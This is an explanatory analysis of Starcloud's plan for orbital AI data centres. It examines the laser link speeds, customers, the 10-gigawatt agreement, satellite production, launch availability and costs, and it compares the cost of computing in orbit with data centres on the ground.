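Google's team sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction through one pair of these devices on a laboratory bench. The team thinks tens of terabits a second should be possible between satellites. The table applies these speeds to the ten-satellite example.

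| Link for each group of 100 GPUs | Speed each way | One exchange | All exchanges in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink Mini Laser | 25 Gbit/s | 81 seconds | 9.6 years |
| Google's bench test | 800 Gbit/s | 2.5 seconds | 109 days |
| Low end of Google's target | 10,000 Gbit/s | 0.2 seconds | 9 days |
| Ground cluster | 40,000 Gbit/s | 0.05 seconds | 2 days |

Training would be slow but practical at the speed reached in the bench test, and the links would add very little time at the target speed. The satellites would have to keep their lasers aimed at each other while small differences in gravity and air drag pushed them out of position. A mistake could cause a collision a few hundred metres from dozens of other satellites. Google plans a first test in 2027 on satellites from Planet Labs.

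One such cluster would also be small, with about 16 megawatts across 81 satellites of 200 kilowatts each. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that training a leading model takes a data centre as large as the largest on Earth, which he put at perhaps 300 megawatts.

Another way to shorten the links is to put more chips on one satellite. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a long row of panels connected by copper cables, which would carry 800 gigabits a second over half a metre.

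In *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), satellites flying separately would handle communications and computing close to users, while tight formations in dawn-dusk orbits would serve as the data centres. Starcloud plans to do data-centre work in dawn-dusk orbits with satellites that fly separately. This is cheaper and safer than flying in formation, and it suits inference.

### Starcloud's move from training to inference

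*Why we should train AI in space*, the 2024 white paper, described inference as a use for leftover GPU capacity. In its early pitch on Y Combinator's site, the company asked to hear from operators and customers of very large training clusters.

By early 2026 Johnston was telling Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-3 was "all for inference, essentially". He called the size of a training cluster a "moving goalpost". By the time Starcloud could dock together a 300-megawatt structure, he said, the largest data centre on Earth would probably be ten times bigger. But the company's announcement of the laser order in May still listed training as a long-term use.

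The change makes the plan much more realistic, because the lasers Starcloud has ordered are fast enough for inference but far too slow for ordinary training. It also puts Starcloud in a more competitive market, because inference can run in any medium-sized data centre with spare power, while a company that needs a gigawatt in one place for training has few options.

### Who has agreed to pay

Starcloud is unlikely to earn much regular income from computing before 2027, according to Sacra's *Starcloud* (2026). The table lists possible customers in order of readiness.

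| Customer | What they would buy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of other satellites | Processing of images and radar data | Signed, according to Johnston; terms not published |
| US government agencies | Computing for military and other government satellites | Some signed, according to Johnston; no agency named |
| Crusoe | Room for its own cloud module on Starcloud-2 | Both companies announced it in October 2025 |
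| AWS | A place for its hardware on Starcloud-2 | Planned; payment terms not published |
| Crusoe, from 2032 | 10 gigawatts of power | Apparently a letter of intent |
| Other large cloud companies | Long-term power contracts | Under discussion in March; none announced |

Johnston said in Reuters' *Starcloud reaches $1.1 billion valuation as AI space race heats up* (2026) that the company's main committed contracts were to serve other spacecraft, particularly Earth-observation and US military satellites. A satellite would send its raw data to Starcloud by laser, and Starcloud would send only the result to Earth, such as the position of a ship. Johnston's example was 10 terabytes of ocean images, which would take 53 minutes to transfer at 25 gigabits a second.

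Starcloud planned to begin by using the H100 on Starcloud-1 to analyse radar data from Capella Space during 2026, according to GeekWire. Johnston has since said that the satellite ran a model on radar data. Starcloud-2 will be the company's first satellite with Starlink lasers, so the data probably went up to Starcloud-1 by radio. That would test the analysis but not measure how much time is saved by processing data in orbit.

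A satellite needs a laser terminal to send large amounts of data to Starcloud, but if it has a Starlink terminal, it can also send the raw data to the ground, which weakens the case for this service. At 25 gigabits a second, it could send 270 terabytes a day. The satellites with the worst bottleneck have no lasers, so they can't easily reach Starcloud either. Starcloud would still be useful if relaying raw data through Starlink is expensive, or if a customer wants to avoid using the ground at all.

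Johnston also said that satellites on the laser network of the US military's Space Development Agency would be able to connect. The agency has its own standard for laser terminals, and Starcloud doesn't appear to have explained how satellites using that standard would link to Starlink's.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1 was already running work for military customers. The Next Web reports that the two Starcloud-2 satellites will run inference for customers that include US government agencies. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, is an early investor, which makes government interest more believable. Johnston told Foust that defence work is a much smaller market than ordinary data centres.

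Starcloud also offers Starcloud-2 to users on the ground for secure storage and "sovereign" cloud computing, which it describes as fully independent of Earth. Buyers of sovereign cloud services usually want their data outside the reach of foreign governments. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so a European buyer's data on a US-registered satellite would still be subject to US law.

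**Hosted hardware.** Crusoe, which builds and runs AI data centres, is the best-documented customer. Crusoe (2025) announced that it would put a module running its cloud software on a Starcloud satellite in late 2026 and offer limited GPU capacity by early 2027. The satellite is now due in 2027, so Crusoe can offer that capacity on schedule only if the launch comes early in the year.

Payload reports that Starcloud-2 will also carry an Nvidia Blackwell chip, bitcoin-mining chips and AWS Outposts hardware, which Amazon's cloud division normally installs in customers' buildings. Starcloud calls AWS, Google and Nvidia partners. A partner might pay for its place on the satellite or supply hardware in exchange for test results.

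In the long run, Starcloud wants to rent out satellites with power, cooling and data links, and have customers install their own chips. This would spare Starcloud the cost of the chips. Johnston compared the plan to the business of Equinix, which rents out space in data centres. He expects that Starcloud will have to sell computing directly at first, because nobody will trust it with their chips until it has shown a few times that the satellites work.

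### Can hosted payloads pay for Starcloud-2?

In March Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud-2's hosted payloads "actually cover the whole cost of the development". He told Foust that the satellite would pay for itself through contracts for "cloud and edge services", meaning computing sold by Starcloud. These are different kinds of income, because a customer may pay to install equipment before launch, while Starcloud earns most of its computing income only if the satellite works.

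Starcloud hasn't published the development cost of Starcloud-2. In December 2025 Johnston told GeekWire that the $34 million raised by then would last through at least the next two launches. That money had also paid for Starcloud-1 and the company's staff, so $20 million is a reasonable guess.

Johnston says customers in space will pay 100 to 1,000 times the normal price for an hour on a GPU. If the normal price is $2.50, that is $250 to $2,500. Starcloud would have to sell 80,000 hours at the lower price or 8,000 at the higher one to earn $20 million. An 8-kilowatt satellite can run about four GPUs, if each needs as much power as those on Starcloud-3. That gives 175,000 GPU hours over five years, of which Starcloud would need to sell 46% at the lower price or 5% at the higher one.

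The claim is therefore possible, but it depends on prices that no customer has confirmed. It could also be true in a narrower sense than it sounds, because "development" may exclude the costs of launching and operating the satellite. However, Johnston separately told SpaceNews that revenue would exceed the cost of designing, building and launching it. A published contract with a price would be much better evidence than either statement.

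### The 10-gigawatt agreement

Starcloud's largest claimed revenue figure is also its least certain. Johnston told GeekWire that Crusoe had a $13.1 billion contract for 10 gigawatts over five years from 2032, at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The arithmetic is correct, but he told Sequoia Capital that the 3-cent price came from a letter of intent, which is normally non-binding. Crusoe announced only that the two companies have "aligned" to power larger data centres in space, and gave no amount, price or date.

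Ten gigawatts would take 50,000 Starcloud-3s, nearly twice the 26,000 that Starcloud could keep in orbit at its planned production rate.

The price also looks too low. At 3 cents, one Starcloud-3 would earn about $263,000 over five years. Launching the three-tonne satellite would cost $1.5 million at $500 per kilogram, the price below which Johnston expects to compete with data centres on the ground. He puts Starcloud's infrastructure cost at just under $5 million per megawatt. For 10 gigawatts, that is nearly $50 billion, almost four times what the agreement would bring in. Starcloud could make up the difference by charging separate rent for the satellites, as data-centre landlords do for their buildings, but Johnston described the 3 cents as the price of a box that includes cooling and data links.

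In March Johnston told Reuters that Starcloud was working on binding power contracts with large cloud companies and would announce them "in the coming months". It appears to have announced none by early December. Its main new agreement since the August financing is for the 2028 lunar flight with Firefly that Boyle reported. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which is a good reason to process data there, but the mission is a demonstration and Starcloud has not named a paying customer for it.

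## Building the satellites and finding rockets to launch them

Starcloud is setting up production lines for Starcloud-3 in a 100,000-square-foot (about 9,300-square-metre) building in Woodinville, near Redmond, according to the August press release reprinted by Offshore Source (2026). In March SpaceNews reported that the site was 3,000 square metres, so the company may have taken about three times the space it first planned. Johnston said then that Starcloud had to build the satellite in-house "because the cost equation is brutal".

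### A factory for 100 satellites a week

Johnston's goal of 100 satellites a week has no published date. To meet it, the factory, running day and night, would have to finish a three-tonne satellite about every 100 minutes. In August Starcloud had 25 employees and had built one 60-kilogram satellite.

Only SpaceX has worked at anything like this speed. It launched a little over 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025, or about 60 a week, and each weighed well under a tonne.

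By the estimates in earlier sections, building 100 Starcloud-3s a week would take at least 74,000 square metres of solar panel (about ten football pitches), up to 38,000 square metres of radiator and around 10,000 GPUs every week. Customers might supply some of the GPUs.

The Woodinville building looks too small to produce 100 satellites a week. Twelve unfolded Starcloud-3 solar arrays would cover its whole floor. If each satellite spent four weeks in assembly and testing, 400 would be inside at any time, with 23 square metres each, including aisles, stores and test chambers. The site is probably large enough to develop Starcloud-3 and build it at a modest rate. To reach 100 a week, Starcloud would need to add buildings or buy large parts of the satellite ready-made.

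A single design should help Starcloud build the satellites. Starcloud (2026) wrote in its FCC application that all the satellites would have the same size, mass and control systems, and would differ only in their computing hardware.

### How a five-year life limits the fleet

At 100 a week, Starcloud would build 5,200 satellites a year and need about 17 years to make 88,000. But Starcloud's *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026), the technical form in the application, gives each satellite an operational life of five years from launch. The first ones would burn up about 12 years before the last ones flew. The largest fleet a factory can sustain is:

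N = R × L

Launching 5,200 satellites a year, each with a life of five years, gives the ceiling of 26,000 in orbit already mentioned. Reaching it would require every launch to succeed and no satellite to fail early.

In its comments on the application, the American Astronomical Society (2026) also used the figure of 17,600 replacements a year for the full fleet. If the satellites lasted ten years, that number would halve to 8,800 a year, or about 170 a week, but the fleet would contain much older chips.

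The five years include the time a satellite spends reaching its working orbit. Starcloud plans to release its satellites at a lower altitude, where air drag would soon bring down any that failed. The rest would then climb to between 600 and 850 kilometres under their own power.

The climb takes propellant, which Starcloud's debris report describes as water-based. With a simple steam thruster, a satellite released at 350 kilometres would use about 8% of its mass in water to reach 600 kilometres, or 14% to reach 850. For a three-tonne satellite, that is roughly 230 to 430 kilograms. Thrusters that use electricity to speed up the exhaust would need much less. Starcloud hasn't said whether its three-tonne figure includes propellant.

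### Falcon 9 closes to commercial customers

Starcloud-1 flew on SpaceX's Falcon 9, and both Starcloud-2 satellites are due to fly on it too. The rocket flew 165 times in 2025 and delivered every payload to orbit, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings past 2028* (2026).

SpaceX has not formally announced a retirement date for the Falcon 9. *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) quotes SpaceX's IPO prospectus, in which the company expected Falcon 9 launches to "decrease over time" while the rocket kept flying NASA crews and national security satellites. Earlier in 2026, satellite companies said SpaceX had stopped taking rideshare reservations for launches after late 2028 or early 2029. By September, executives at a Paris conference were saying privately that they could no longer buy a Falcon 9 flight for any commercial mission.

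*A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026) describes a less complete closure, with no bookings beyond the end of 2028. Customers with existing contracts may also have more room to negotiate. In late October the satellite maker Astranis upgraded to a whole Falcon 9 for its next six satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Astranis Plans Dedicated Falcon 9 to Launch 6 MicroGEO Satellites*). Falcon 9 will probably keep flying for the US government after commercial customers lose access to it, so reports in August that it "retires in 2028" were too simple.

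Payload described Starcloud's August round as partly a response to this shortage. Other companies have responded in different ways:

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| Portal Space Systems | Bought a whole Falcon 9 for 2028 and is selling the spare room, including places for ten Kepler satellites |
| SEOPS | Expanded its programme of rideshare flights on rockets it books itself |
| Google | Ordered a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn for Project Suncatcher |
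| Cowboy Space | Began developing its own rocket for its orbital data centres |
| Starcloud | Booked two rideshare places in 2027 and raised money for later launches |

Of the companies in the table that plan thousands of satellites, Starcloud has launch bookings that cover the shortest period and the least mass. Johnston told TechCrunch that it would be "challenging for us" if Starcloud couldn't book any SpaceX capacity in 2029, The Next Web reported.

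### How many Starship flights the plan needs

Launching 88,000 Starcloud-3s would take 1,760 Starship flights if each carried 50 satellites, a load of 150 tonnes. SpaceX says the current version of Starship can carry more than 100 tonnes, and 100 tonnes would be about 33 satellites. A near-polar orbit lowers the capacity further, because the rocket gets no help from Earth's rotation.

Starship's heaviest publicly documented load was the 26 Starlink V3 satellites it released in November 2026. A common estimate puts each satellite at about two tonnes, which would make the load roughly as heavy as 17 Starcloud-3s. SpaceX may have kept the load light because this was a test flight.

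| Starcloud-3s per flight | Flights to launch 88,000 | Flights a year to keep 88,000 in orbit | Flights a year at 100 satellites a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (150 tonnes) | 1,760 | 352 | 104 |
| 33 (100 tonnes) | 2,667 | 533 | 158 |
| 17 (about the November load) | 5,176 | 1,035 | 306 |

The world made a little over 300 orbital launches in 2025, about half of them on Falcon 9. Even with 50 satellites on each Starship, replacing worn-out Starcloud-3s would take more launches a year than that worldwide total.

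The gap is wider when measured by mass. Replacing 17,600 satellites a year would mean lifting 52,800 tonnes. A Falcon 9 that lands its booster can carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit, so 165 fully loaded launches would lift about 2,800 tonnes, roughly a nineteenth of what Starcloud would need.

The plan therefore assumes a launch industry that doesn't exist yet. Starcloud's application refers to reusable rockets, "like Starship and others", that will carry millions of tonnes a year. Even if they carried one million tonnes, Starcloud's replacement satellites would take up only about 5% of that capacity. Elon Musk envisions thousands of Starship launches a year from at least three sites, according to *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026). SpaceX had flown Starship four times in 2026 by mid-November.

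The factory's 100 satellites a week would be easier to launch. At SpaceX's stated capacity, they would need two to three flights a week, fewer than Falcon 9 averaged in 2025. But most Falcon 9 flights that year carried SpaceX's own satellites.

### Where Starship stands

When Starcloud announced its financing in August, Starship had never reached orbit. The Next Web reported in its article on the round that Musk had just postponed by a few months the first attempt to catch the returning upper stage.

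SpaceX has since done both. In September a Starship made almost two orbits, released satellites and came down in the north Pacific after about three hours. The next Starship lifted off from Starbase in Texas on 13 November, released 26 Starlink satellites and orbited Earth 14 times. Two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it 22.5 hours after launch (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*).

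SpaceX had also planned to catch the booster, the rocket's first stage, on that flight, but didn't recover it because the booster diverted itself to a splashdown in the Gulf. Boyle attributes the diversion to a fuel-system alarm, and Smith to the booster being out of position. SpaceX was still investigating. It had caught three boosters on earlier flights and has reused some of them, but it has not yet recovered both stages from one flight and flown them again soon afterwards.

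Recovery makes low prices possible but doesn't guarantee them. Smith points out that NASA's five space shuttles returned from orbit 133 times in 30 years. But the shuttle remained one of the most expensive ways to reach orbit, largely because it needed so much work between flights. SpaceX's engineers are now examining how well the returned ship's heat shield survived. If they have to replace many of its tiles after each flight, Starship will fly less often and cost more.

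The progress since August supports the earlier of Johnston's two forecasts for Starcloud-3. The American Bazaar reported in March that he expected commercial access in 2028 and 2029, and he later gave Foust a forecast of 2029 or 2030. In March he also expected Starship to carry outside cargo 18 to 24 months after it launched its first working Starlinks. Those flew in September 2026, which would put outside cargo between March and September 2028. But Johnston was probably counting from the start of regular service, and two test flights don't amount to regular service.

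Outside customers will also have to compete for room on Starship, which SpaceX needs for its new Starlinks, its own orbital data centres and NASA's Moon landings. The landings require refuelling the ship in orbit, which SpaceX still has to show it can do. More launch sites would help. SpaceX was preparing its first Starship launch from Florida in November and has announced a third site in Louisiana.

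Unlike most of these customers, Starcloud doesn't have to wait for SpaceX to offer a Starship with a larger door. At first, cargo will leave Starship through a narrow slot, which suits flat satellites such as Starlinks but not the tall, boxy shapes of most commercial ones. Starcloud designed Starcloud-3 for the dispenser that pushes Starlinks through the slot, but this makes the satellite harder to move to another rocket. The Starlink V3s that use this dispenser are too large for a Falcon 9, and Starcloud-3 probably is as well.

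### What launches cost

SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 rideshare was about $6,500 per kilogram in 2025 and had been rising by roughly $500 a year. At the 2025 price, launching one 450-kilogram Starcloud-2 costs about $2.9 million. If the price keeps rising at the same rate, the launch will cost about $3.4 million in 2027. A whole Falcon 9 costs about $70 million, or around $4,100 per kilogram if the customer can fill it.

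Starship has no public price list, and CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026) reports only Musk's general claim that it will dramatically lower launch costs. Forecasts differ by a factor of about 20. Johnston told McKinsey that prices could fall to about $500 per kilogram, his break-even point with data centres on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues projected in the Project Suncatcher paper that prices would reach $200 per kilogram or less by about 2035 if they keep falling as they have in the past, which they thought would take about 180 Starship flights a year. The lowest figure comes from TBPN Digest's *Star Cloud founder defends space-based GPU compute* (2025), a summary of an interview. It reports that Starcloud's economics depended on Starship flights costing $2–3 million within three to five years, or $20–30 per kilogram with 100 tonnes on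 board.

| Price basis | Per kg | One Starcloud-3 | 88,000 Starcloud-3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 rideshare, 2025 | $6,500 | $19.5 million | $1.7 trillion |
| Whole Falcon 9, full | $4,100 | $12.3 million | $1.1 trillion |
| Johnston's break-even price | $500 | $1.5 million | $132 billion |
| Google's projection for about 2035 | $200 | $0.6 million | $53 billion |
| $2–3 million a flight | $20–30 | $60,000–90,000 | $5–8 billion |

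The Falcon 9 rows are only for comparison, since Starcloud-3 probably wouldn't fit.

SpaceX could reach Johnston's price of $500 per kilogram without making a Starship flight any cheaper than a Falcon 9 flight is now, provided Starship can carry enough. At the Falcon 9's current price per flight, a Starship carrying 100 tonnes would work out at $700 per kilogram, and one carrying 150 tonnes at about $470.

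The $2–3 million figure is much harder to believe as a price. A flight might eventually cost SpaceX about that much if both stages needed almost no work between launches. But SpaceX has no reason to sell flights at cost while customers have few alternatives, and it could keep most of the saving.

Even at $500 per kilogram, Starcloud's entire $250 million would launch only about 167 Starcloud-3s, less than two weeks' output at the planned production rate, and leave no money to build them. Keeping 88,000 satellites in orbit would cost about $26 billion a year in launches alone.

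### The fallback to smaller satellites

In March, according to The American Bazaar, Johnston said Starcloud would keep launching its smaller satellites on Falcon 9 if Starship was late. He said the company could not compete on energy costs until Starship flew often.

That fallback would provide very little computing. A Falcon 9 could carry at most 37 Starcloud-2s by mass, with a combined power of 296 kilowatts, about as much as one and a half Starcloud-3s. The launch would cost about $70 million. Customers such as the military might pay enough to justify that, but the approach couldn't scale to gigawatts.

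It also depended on being able to buy more Falcon 9 flights. If the executives in Paris were right, Starcloud could now get more than its two places only by buying room from a company that already has a flight, such as Portal. If Dominik's account is right, it could still book directly, but only until the end of 2028. Starcloud could then go more than a year without a SpaceX launch if Starship doesn't take outside cargo until 2030.

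During that gap, Starcloud could keep serving its first customers with the 16 kilowatts from Starcloud-2, which should work until 2032 if it launches in 2027 and has the same five-year life. The lunar flight that Boyle reported will also carry Starcloud hardware on another company's spacecraft.

Starcloud could keep building small satellites and switch rockets. A 450-kilogram satellite fits on many launchers, including Europe's Vega C and several new American ones, but few could carry a three-tonne satellite shaped for Starship's slot. Starcloud would probably pay more per kilogram than on a Falcon 9 rideshare, since the low price was one of the main reasons small satellites used Falcon 9.

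### Other heavy rockets

US export rules keep American satellites off Chinese rockets, so Starcloud's alternatives to SpaceX are mostly American rockets that have stopped flying or haven't flown yet. The table compares the rockets by how many three-tonne Starcloud-3s each could lift to a low orbit, though fewer may fit inside the nose cone.

| Rocket | Approximate capacity | Starcloud-3s by mass | Status |
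|---|---|---|---|
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | 45 tonnes | 15 | Grounded in September 2026 after an explosion |
| New Glenn 9x4 (Blue Origin) | 70 tonnes | 23 | In development |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance) | 27 tonnes | 9 | Grounded in September 2026 |
| Nova Block 2 (Stoke Space) | 15 tonnes | 5 | In development; first launch of any Nova due in early 2027 |
| Neutron (Rocket Lab) | 13 tonnes | 4 | Not yet on the launch pad in August 2026 |
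| Big Iron (Cowboy Space) | Not known | Not known | First launch planned for late 2028 |

New Glenn is the most useful of these rockets for Starcloud because it is large and has already reached orbit. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports an order which shows that at least one builder of computing satellites expects New Glenn to be available. If it isn't, Google can wait longer than Starcloud can.

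Blue Origin wants the larger 9x4 version to fly more than 100 times a year. Jordan Charles, a vice president at the company, told the Paris conference that its engineers had considered rapid production in every design decision, but he gave no date for reaching that launch rate. A hundred flights a year could carry 2,300 Starcloud-3s, less than half of what the Woodinville factory is meant to produce annually.

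Stoke is aiming more directly at Falcon 9's customers. It has raised $1 billion to develop fully reusable rockets (Dinner, 2026, *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*). Its Nova Block 2 rocket would need more than 1,000 flights a year to launch 100 Starcloud-3s a week, but it could carry more than 30 Starcloud-2s per flight, so it suits the fallback better than the main plan.

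Cowboy Space has gone furthest to avoid depending on SpaceX. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) describes an 86-metre rocket. The Next Web reports that an unnamed rival, apparently Cowboy, raised $275 million to build its own rocket, which is more than Starcloud raised in its entire August round. If Big Iron works, Cowboy will control its own launch dates. But it has to develop a rocket and a data-centre satellite at once, and new rockets usually fly later than planned. Starcloud can spend its money on the satellite, and will have avoided the large expense of developing a rocket if Starship opens to customers in 2028 or 2029.

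## Cost compared with data centres on the ground

The hourly price of renting a GPU has to cover a share of the cost of the chip, its power and cooling, the building or satellite that houses it, staff, and interest on the capital. It also has to cover failed chips, unrented hours and, in orbit, the launch. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) concludes that orbital data centres can't yet compete on cost, and leaves a complete comparison to future work. The models published so far each cover part of that comparison.

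### How much of the cost is electricity

Nishball and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. They use 2026 prices for a small installation of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs that draws 30.5 kilowatts. The figures are in dollars per GPU per hour, with small rounding differences.

| | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building with its power and cooling equipment, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
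| Running costs | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| Total after allowing for failures | $2.49 | $10.91 |

The estimate for ground data centres uses an electricity price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 80% of full power, and another 35% for cooling and losses. Electricity then comes to about 18 cents per GPU-hour, so getting it free would cut a ground operator's total cost by 8%.

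Deutsche Bank's analysts reached a similar figure in a July 2026 model of SpaceX's satellites. 龙 summarised the model for a Chinese financial news site in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*. The analysts put the five-year cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre on the ground at $42.5 billion. Electricity, maintenance and staff make up about $4.5 billion of that, or 11%.

An orbital data centre also doesn't need the building, the grid connection or the chillers. In the Nishball breakdown, everything except the servers costs 57 cents per GPU-hour on the ground, or 24% of the total. If the chips cost the same in both places, orbit could save at most that amount, and the satellite and its launch would have to cost less than that for orbit to be cheaper. Johnston told GeekWire that the chips are "by far the most expensive part" and cost much more than the satellite.

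Each GPU in this example accounts for 1.9 kilowatts, so 57 cents per GPU-hour is about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. This figure is a useful comparison for Starcloud's claims because it covers power, cooling and housing for chips, which the company's satellites would also provide.

### The 2024 white paper's table

Starcloud's best-known cost claim is that a 40-megawatt data centre would cost $8.2 million over ten years in space and $167 million on the ground. It comes from a table by Feilden and colleagues:

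| Item | Ground | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for ten years | $140 million, at 4 cents per kWh | $2 million, for the solar array |
| Launch | None | $5 million, for one launch |
| Cooling | $7 million | No amount given |
| Backup power | $20 million | Not needed |
| Radiation shielding | Not needed | $1.2 million |
| Building or satellite body | About equal | About equal |
| All other hardware | About equal | About equal |
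| Total of the priced items | $167 million | $8.2 million |

The two totals leave out most of the cost. Chips fall under "other hardware", which the founders assume costs the same in orbit and on the ground, and don't price. Forethought uses a figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, which comes to about $1 billion for 40 megawatts. If every number in the table were right, putting the data centre in space would save at most 13% of the full cost, rather than the 95% the table seems to show.

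The table also treats a satellite body as costing the same as a building and gives no cost for making the radiators. It has no entry for failed chips, data links, ground control or interest.

Feilden and colleagues' estimate of $2 million for the solar array is much too low. They use a price of 3 cents per watt, which was about the lowest price for bare silicon cells, but a satellite's array also needs a frame, wiring, hinges and testing. Forethought estimates 47 to 75 cents per watt for complete arrays that use cheap silicon cells, and adds extra panels to make up for ageing. On those figures, an array that could supply 40 megawatts for five years would cost $30 million to $48 million.

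One launch isn't enough either, going by the white paper's own estimates. In the table, a single rocket carries the computers, solar array and radiators. But a few pages later, the founders estimate that the solar and radiator modules of the 5-gigawatt design would need about as many launches as the computers, so each 40 megawatts would need at least two. The shielding alone would weigh 40 tonnes, or 40% of the rocket's assumed capacity. The founders also price its launch at $30 per kilogram, although $5 million for 100 tonnes is $50 per kilogram.

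*Feasibility Analysis of Starcloud's $8.2 Million Space Data Centre*, an independent analysis by angadh, estimates up to 22 launches, including four for the solar arrays and four for the radiators. That is probably too many for a new design, because the estimate for the arrays is based on the old, heavy ones on the International Space Station. At Starcloud-3's planned mass of 15 kilograms per kilowatt, a 40-megawatt data centre would weigh 600 tonnes and need six launches.

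The number of launches matters less than the price of each. Even 22 launches at $5 million each would cost $110 million, still less than the $167 million cost on the ground. At the $500 per kilogram that Johnston now uses, launching 600 tonnes would cost $300 million. Each satellite lasts five years, so Starcloud would have to launch that mass twice in ten years, for a total of $600 million. That is 120 times the launch cost in the table.

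Some of the table's simplifications understate the cost of the ground data centre. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $305 million over the ten years, and cooling usually adds more than the 5% the founders allowed. But these corrections are much smaller than the correction for launch costs.

### The claim of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour

In the white paper, Feilden and colleagues put the cost of energy in orbit at about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. By March 2026 the company's figure was about 5 cents, assuming launches cost around $500 per kilogram. At that launch cost, Johnston expects Starcloud-3 to be the first orbital data centre to compete on cost with those on the ground, The American Bazaar reports. Five cents is 25 times the white paper's figure for orbit and more than the 4 cents it assumed for electricity on the ground.

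A 200-kilowatt satellite that runs continuously for five years supplies 8.76 million kilowatt-hours. The table bases the cost of building it on the figure Johnston gave McKinsey for infrastructure, just under $5 million per megawatt. He can't have meant that to include launch, because launching a megawatt's worth of Starcloud-3s would alone cost $7.5 million.

| Starcloud-3, without chips | Cost | Per kWh over five years | Per kWh over ten years |
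|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of 3,000 kg at $500 per kg | $1.5 million | 17 cents | 9 cents |
| Building the satellite | $1.0 million | 11 cents | 6 cents |
| Total | $2.5 million | 29 cents | 14 cents |

Launch alone costs more than three times the claimed 5 cents. To bring it down to 5 cents, the satellite would have to work for 17 years or the launch price would have to fall to $146 per kilogram, and even then no money would be left to build the satellite.

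Starcloud doesn't appear to have published a calculation behind the 5-cent figure. Technology Magazine's *Starcloud Hits US$1.1bn to Solve AI’s ‘Brutal’ Power Crisis* attributes the figure to stripping the satellite down to chips, solar panels and cooling, but a three-tonne satellite already has that design.

The most likely explanation is that Johnston counts only the solar array. Forethought's lighter array would weigh about 1,060 kilograms for 200 kilowatts. Launching it at $500 per kilogram would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour over five years, and the array itself would add about 1 cent. If the array lasted seven years, the total would fall to 5 cents. If Johnston does count only the array, the costs of the radiator, structure, thrusters and shielding would have to appear elsewhere in the accounts, for example as rent.

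That reading doesn't fit everything Johnston has said. He told MCJ that at the 3 cents in the Crusoe agreement, Starcloud could "very easily cover the cost" of designing, building and launching the satellites. But at his own break-even launch price, 3 cents wouldn't cover even the launch.

### Where the $500 break-even comes from

Johnston explained his $500 break-even to MCJ by comparing a solar farm on the ground with one in orbit. Unlike the orbital farm, the one on the ground needs land with permits and batteries for the night. It also needs eight times as many solar cells, but it avoids the cost of a launch.

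Forethought's figures allow a check on this. For one kilowatt of continuous power, the break-even launch price is:

L = (G − H) ÷ m

L is the launch price in dollars per kilogram, G is the cost of the power plant on the ground, H is the cost of the array in orbit, and m is the array's mass in kilograms. For a ground plant with solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine, G is $5,590. For an array like the one on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite, H is $1,198 and m is 17.56 kilograms, so L is $250 per kilogram. The table gives L for the other combinations.

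| Power plant on the ground | Starlink-type array | Lighter array |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, batteries and gas | $250 per kg | $570 per kg |
| Solar and batteries only | $1,090 per kg | $2,320 per kg |

Johnston's $500 is well within this range, so it is reasonable as a comparison of power plants. But the method favours orbit, because it charges the whole ground plant to five years of use, while solar panels on the ground last for decades and land doesn't wear out. If the operator spread the cost of the solar, battery and gas plant over 20 years at 10.3% interest, the break-even would fall from $250 to about $80 per kilogram with a Starlink-type array, and from $570 to $220 with the lighter array. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the batteries would need replacing sooner than that.

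The $500 also looks reasonable when comparing construction costs. Starcloud-3 would cost $7.5 million per megawatt to launch and $5 million to build. The total of $12.5 million is at the low end of the $12 million to $15 million that Johnston gave McKinsey for data centres on the ground. But the satellite burns up after five years, and Nishball and colleagues expect a building to last 15 years.

If Starcloud paid interest on that $12.5 million at 10.3%, the rate Nishball and colleagues use for data centres on the ground, its satellites would cost about 38 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centres on the ground cost about 30 cents on the same terms. The 38 cents is more than seven times the 5 cents Starcloud claims, but the company could still offer computing for only about 6% more than data centres on the ground, because chips make up most of the price.

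Failures widen that gap. If 3% of GPUs failed each year and nobody could replace them, the extra cost would rise from 6% to about 9%. It would be 28% with Nishball and colleagues' allowance for spare chips and radiation faults. These estimates assume Johnston's figures for mass, construction cost and launch price, and Starcloud hasn't yet shown that it can achieve any of them.

### Launch prices in the independent models

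Forethought compared the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing in six scenarios. It assumed the same cost for computing hardware in each, spread the cost of ground facilities over 20 years, and wrote off satellites after five.

| Scenario | Five-year cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar panels and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, with only solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
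| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

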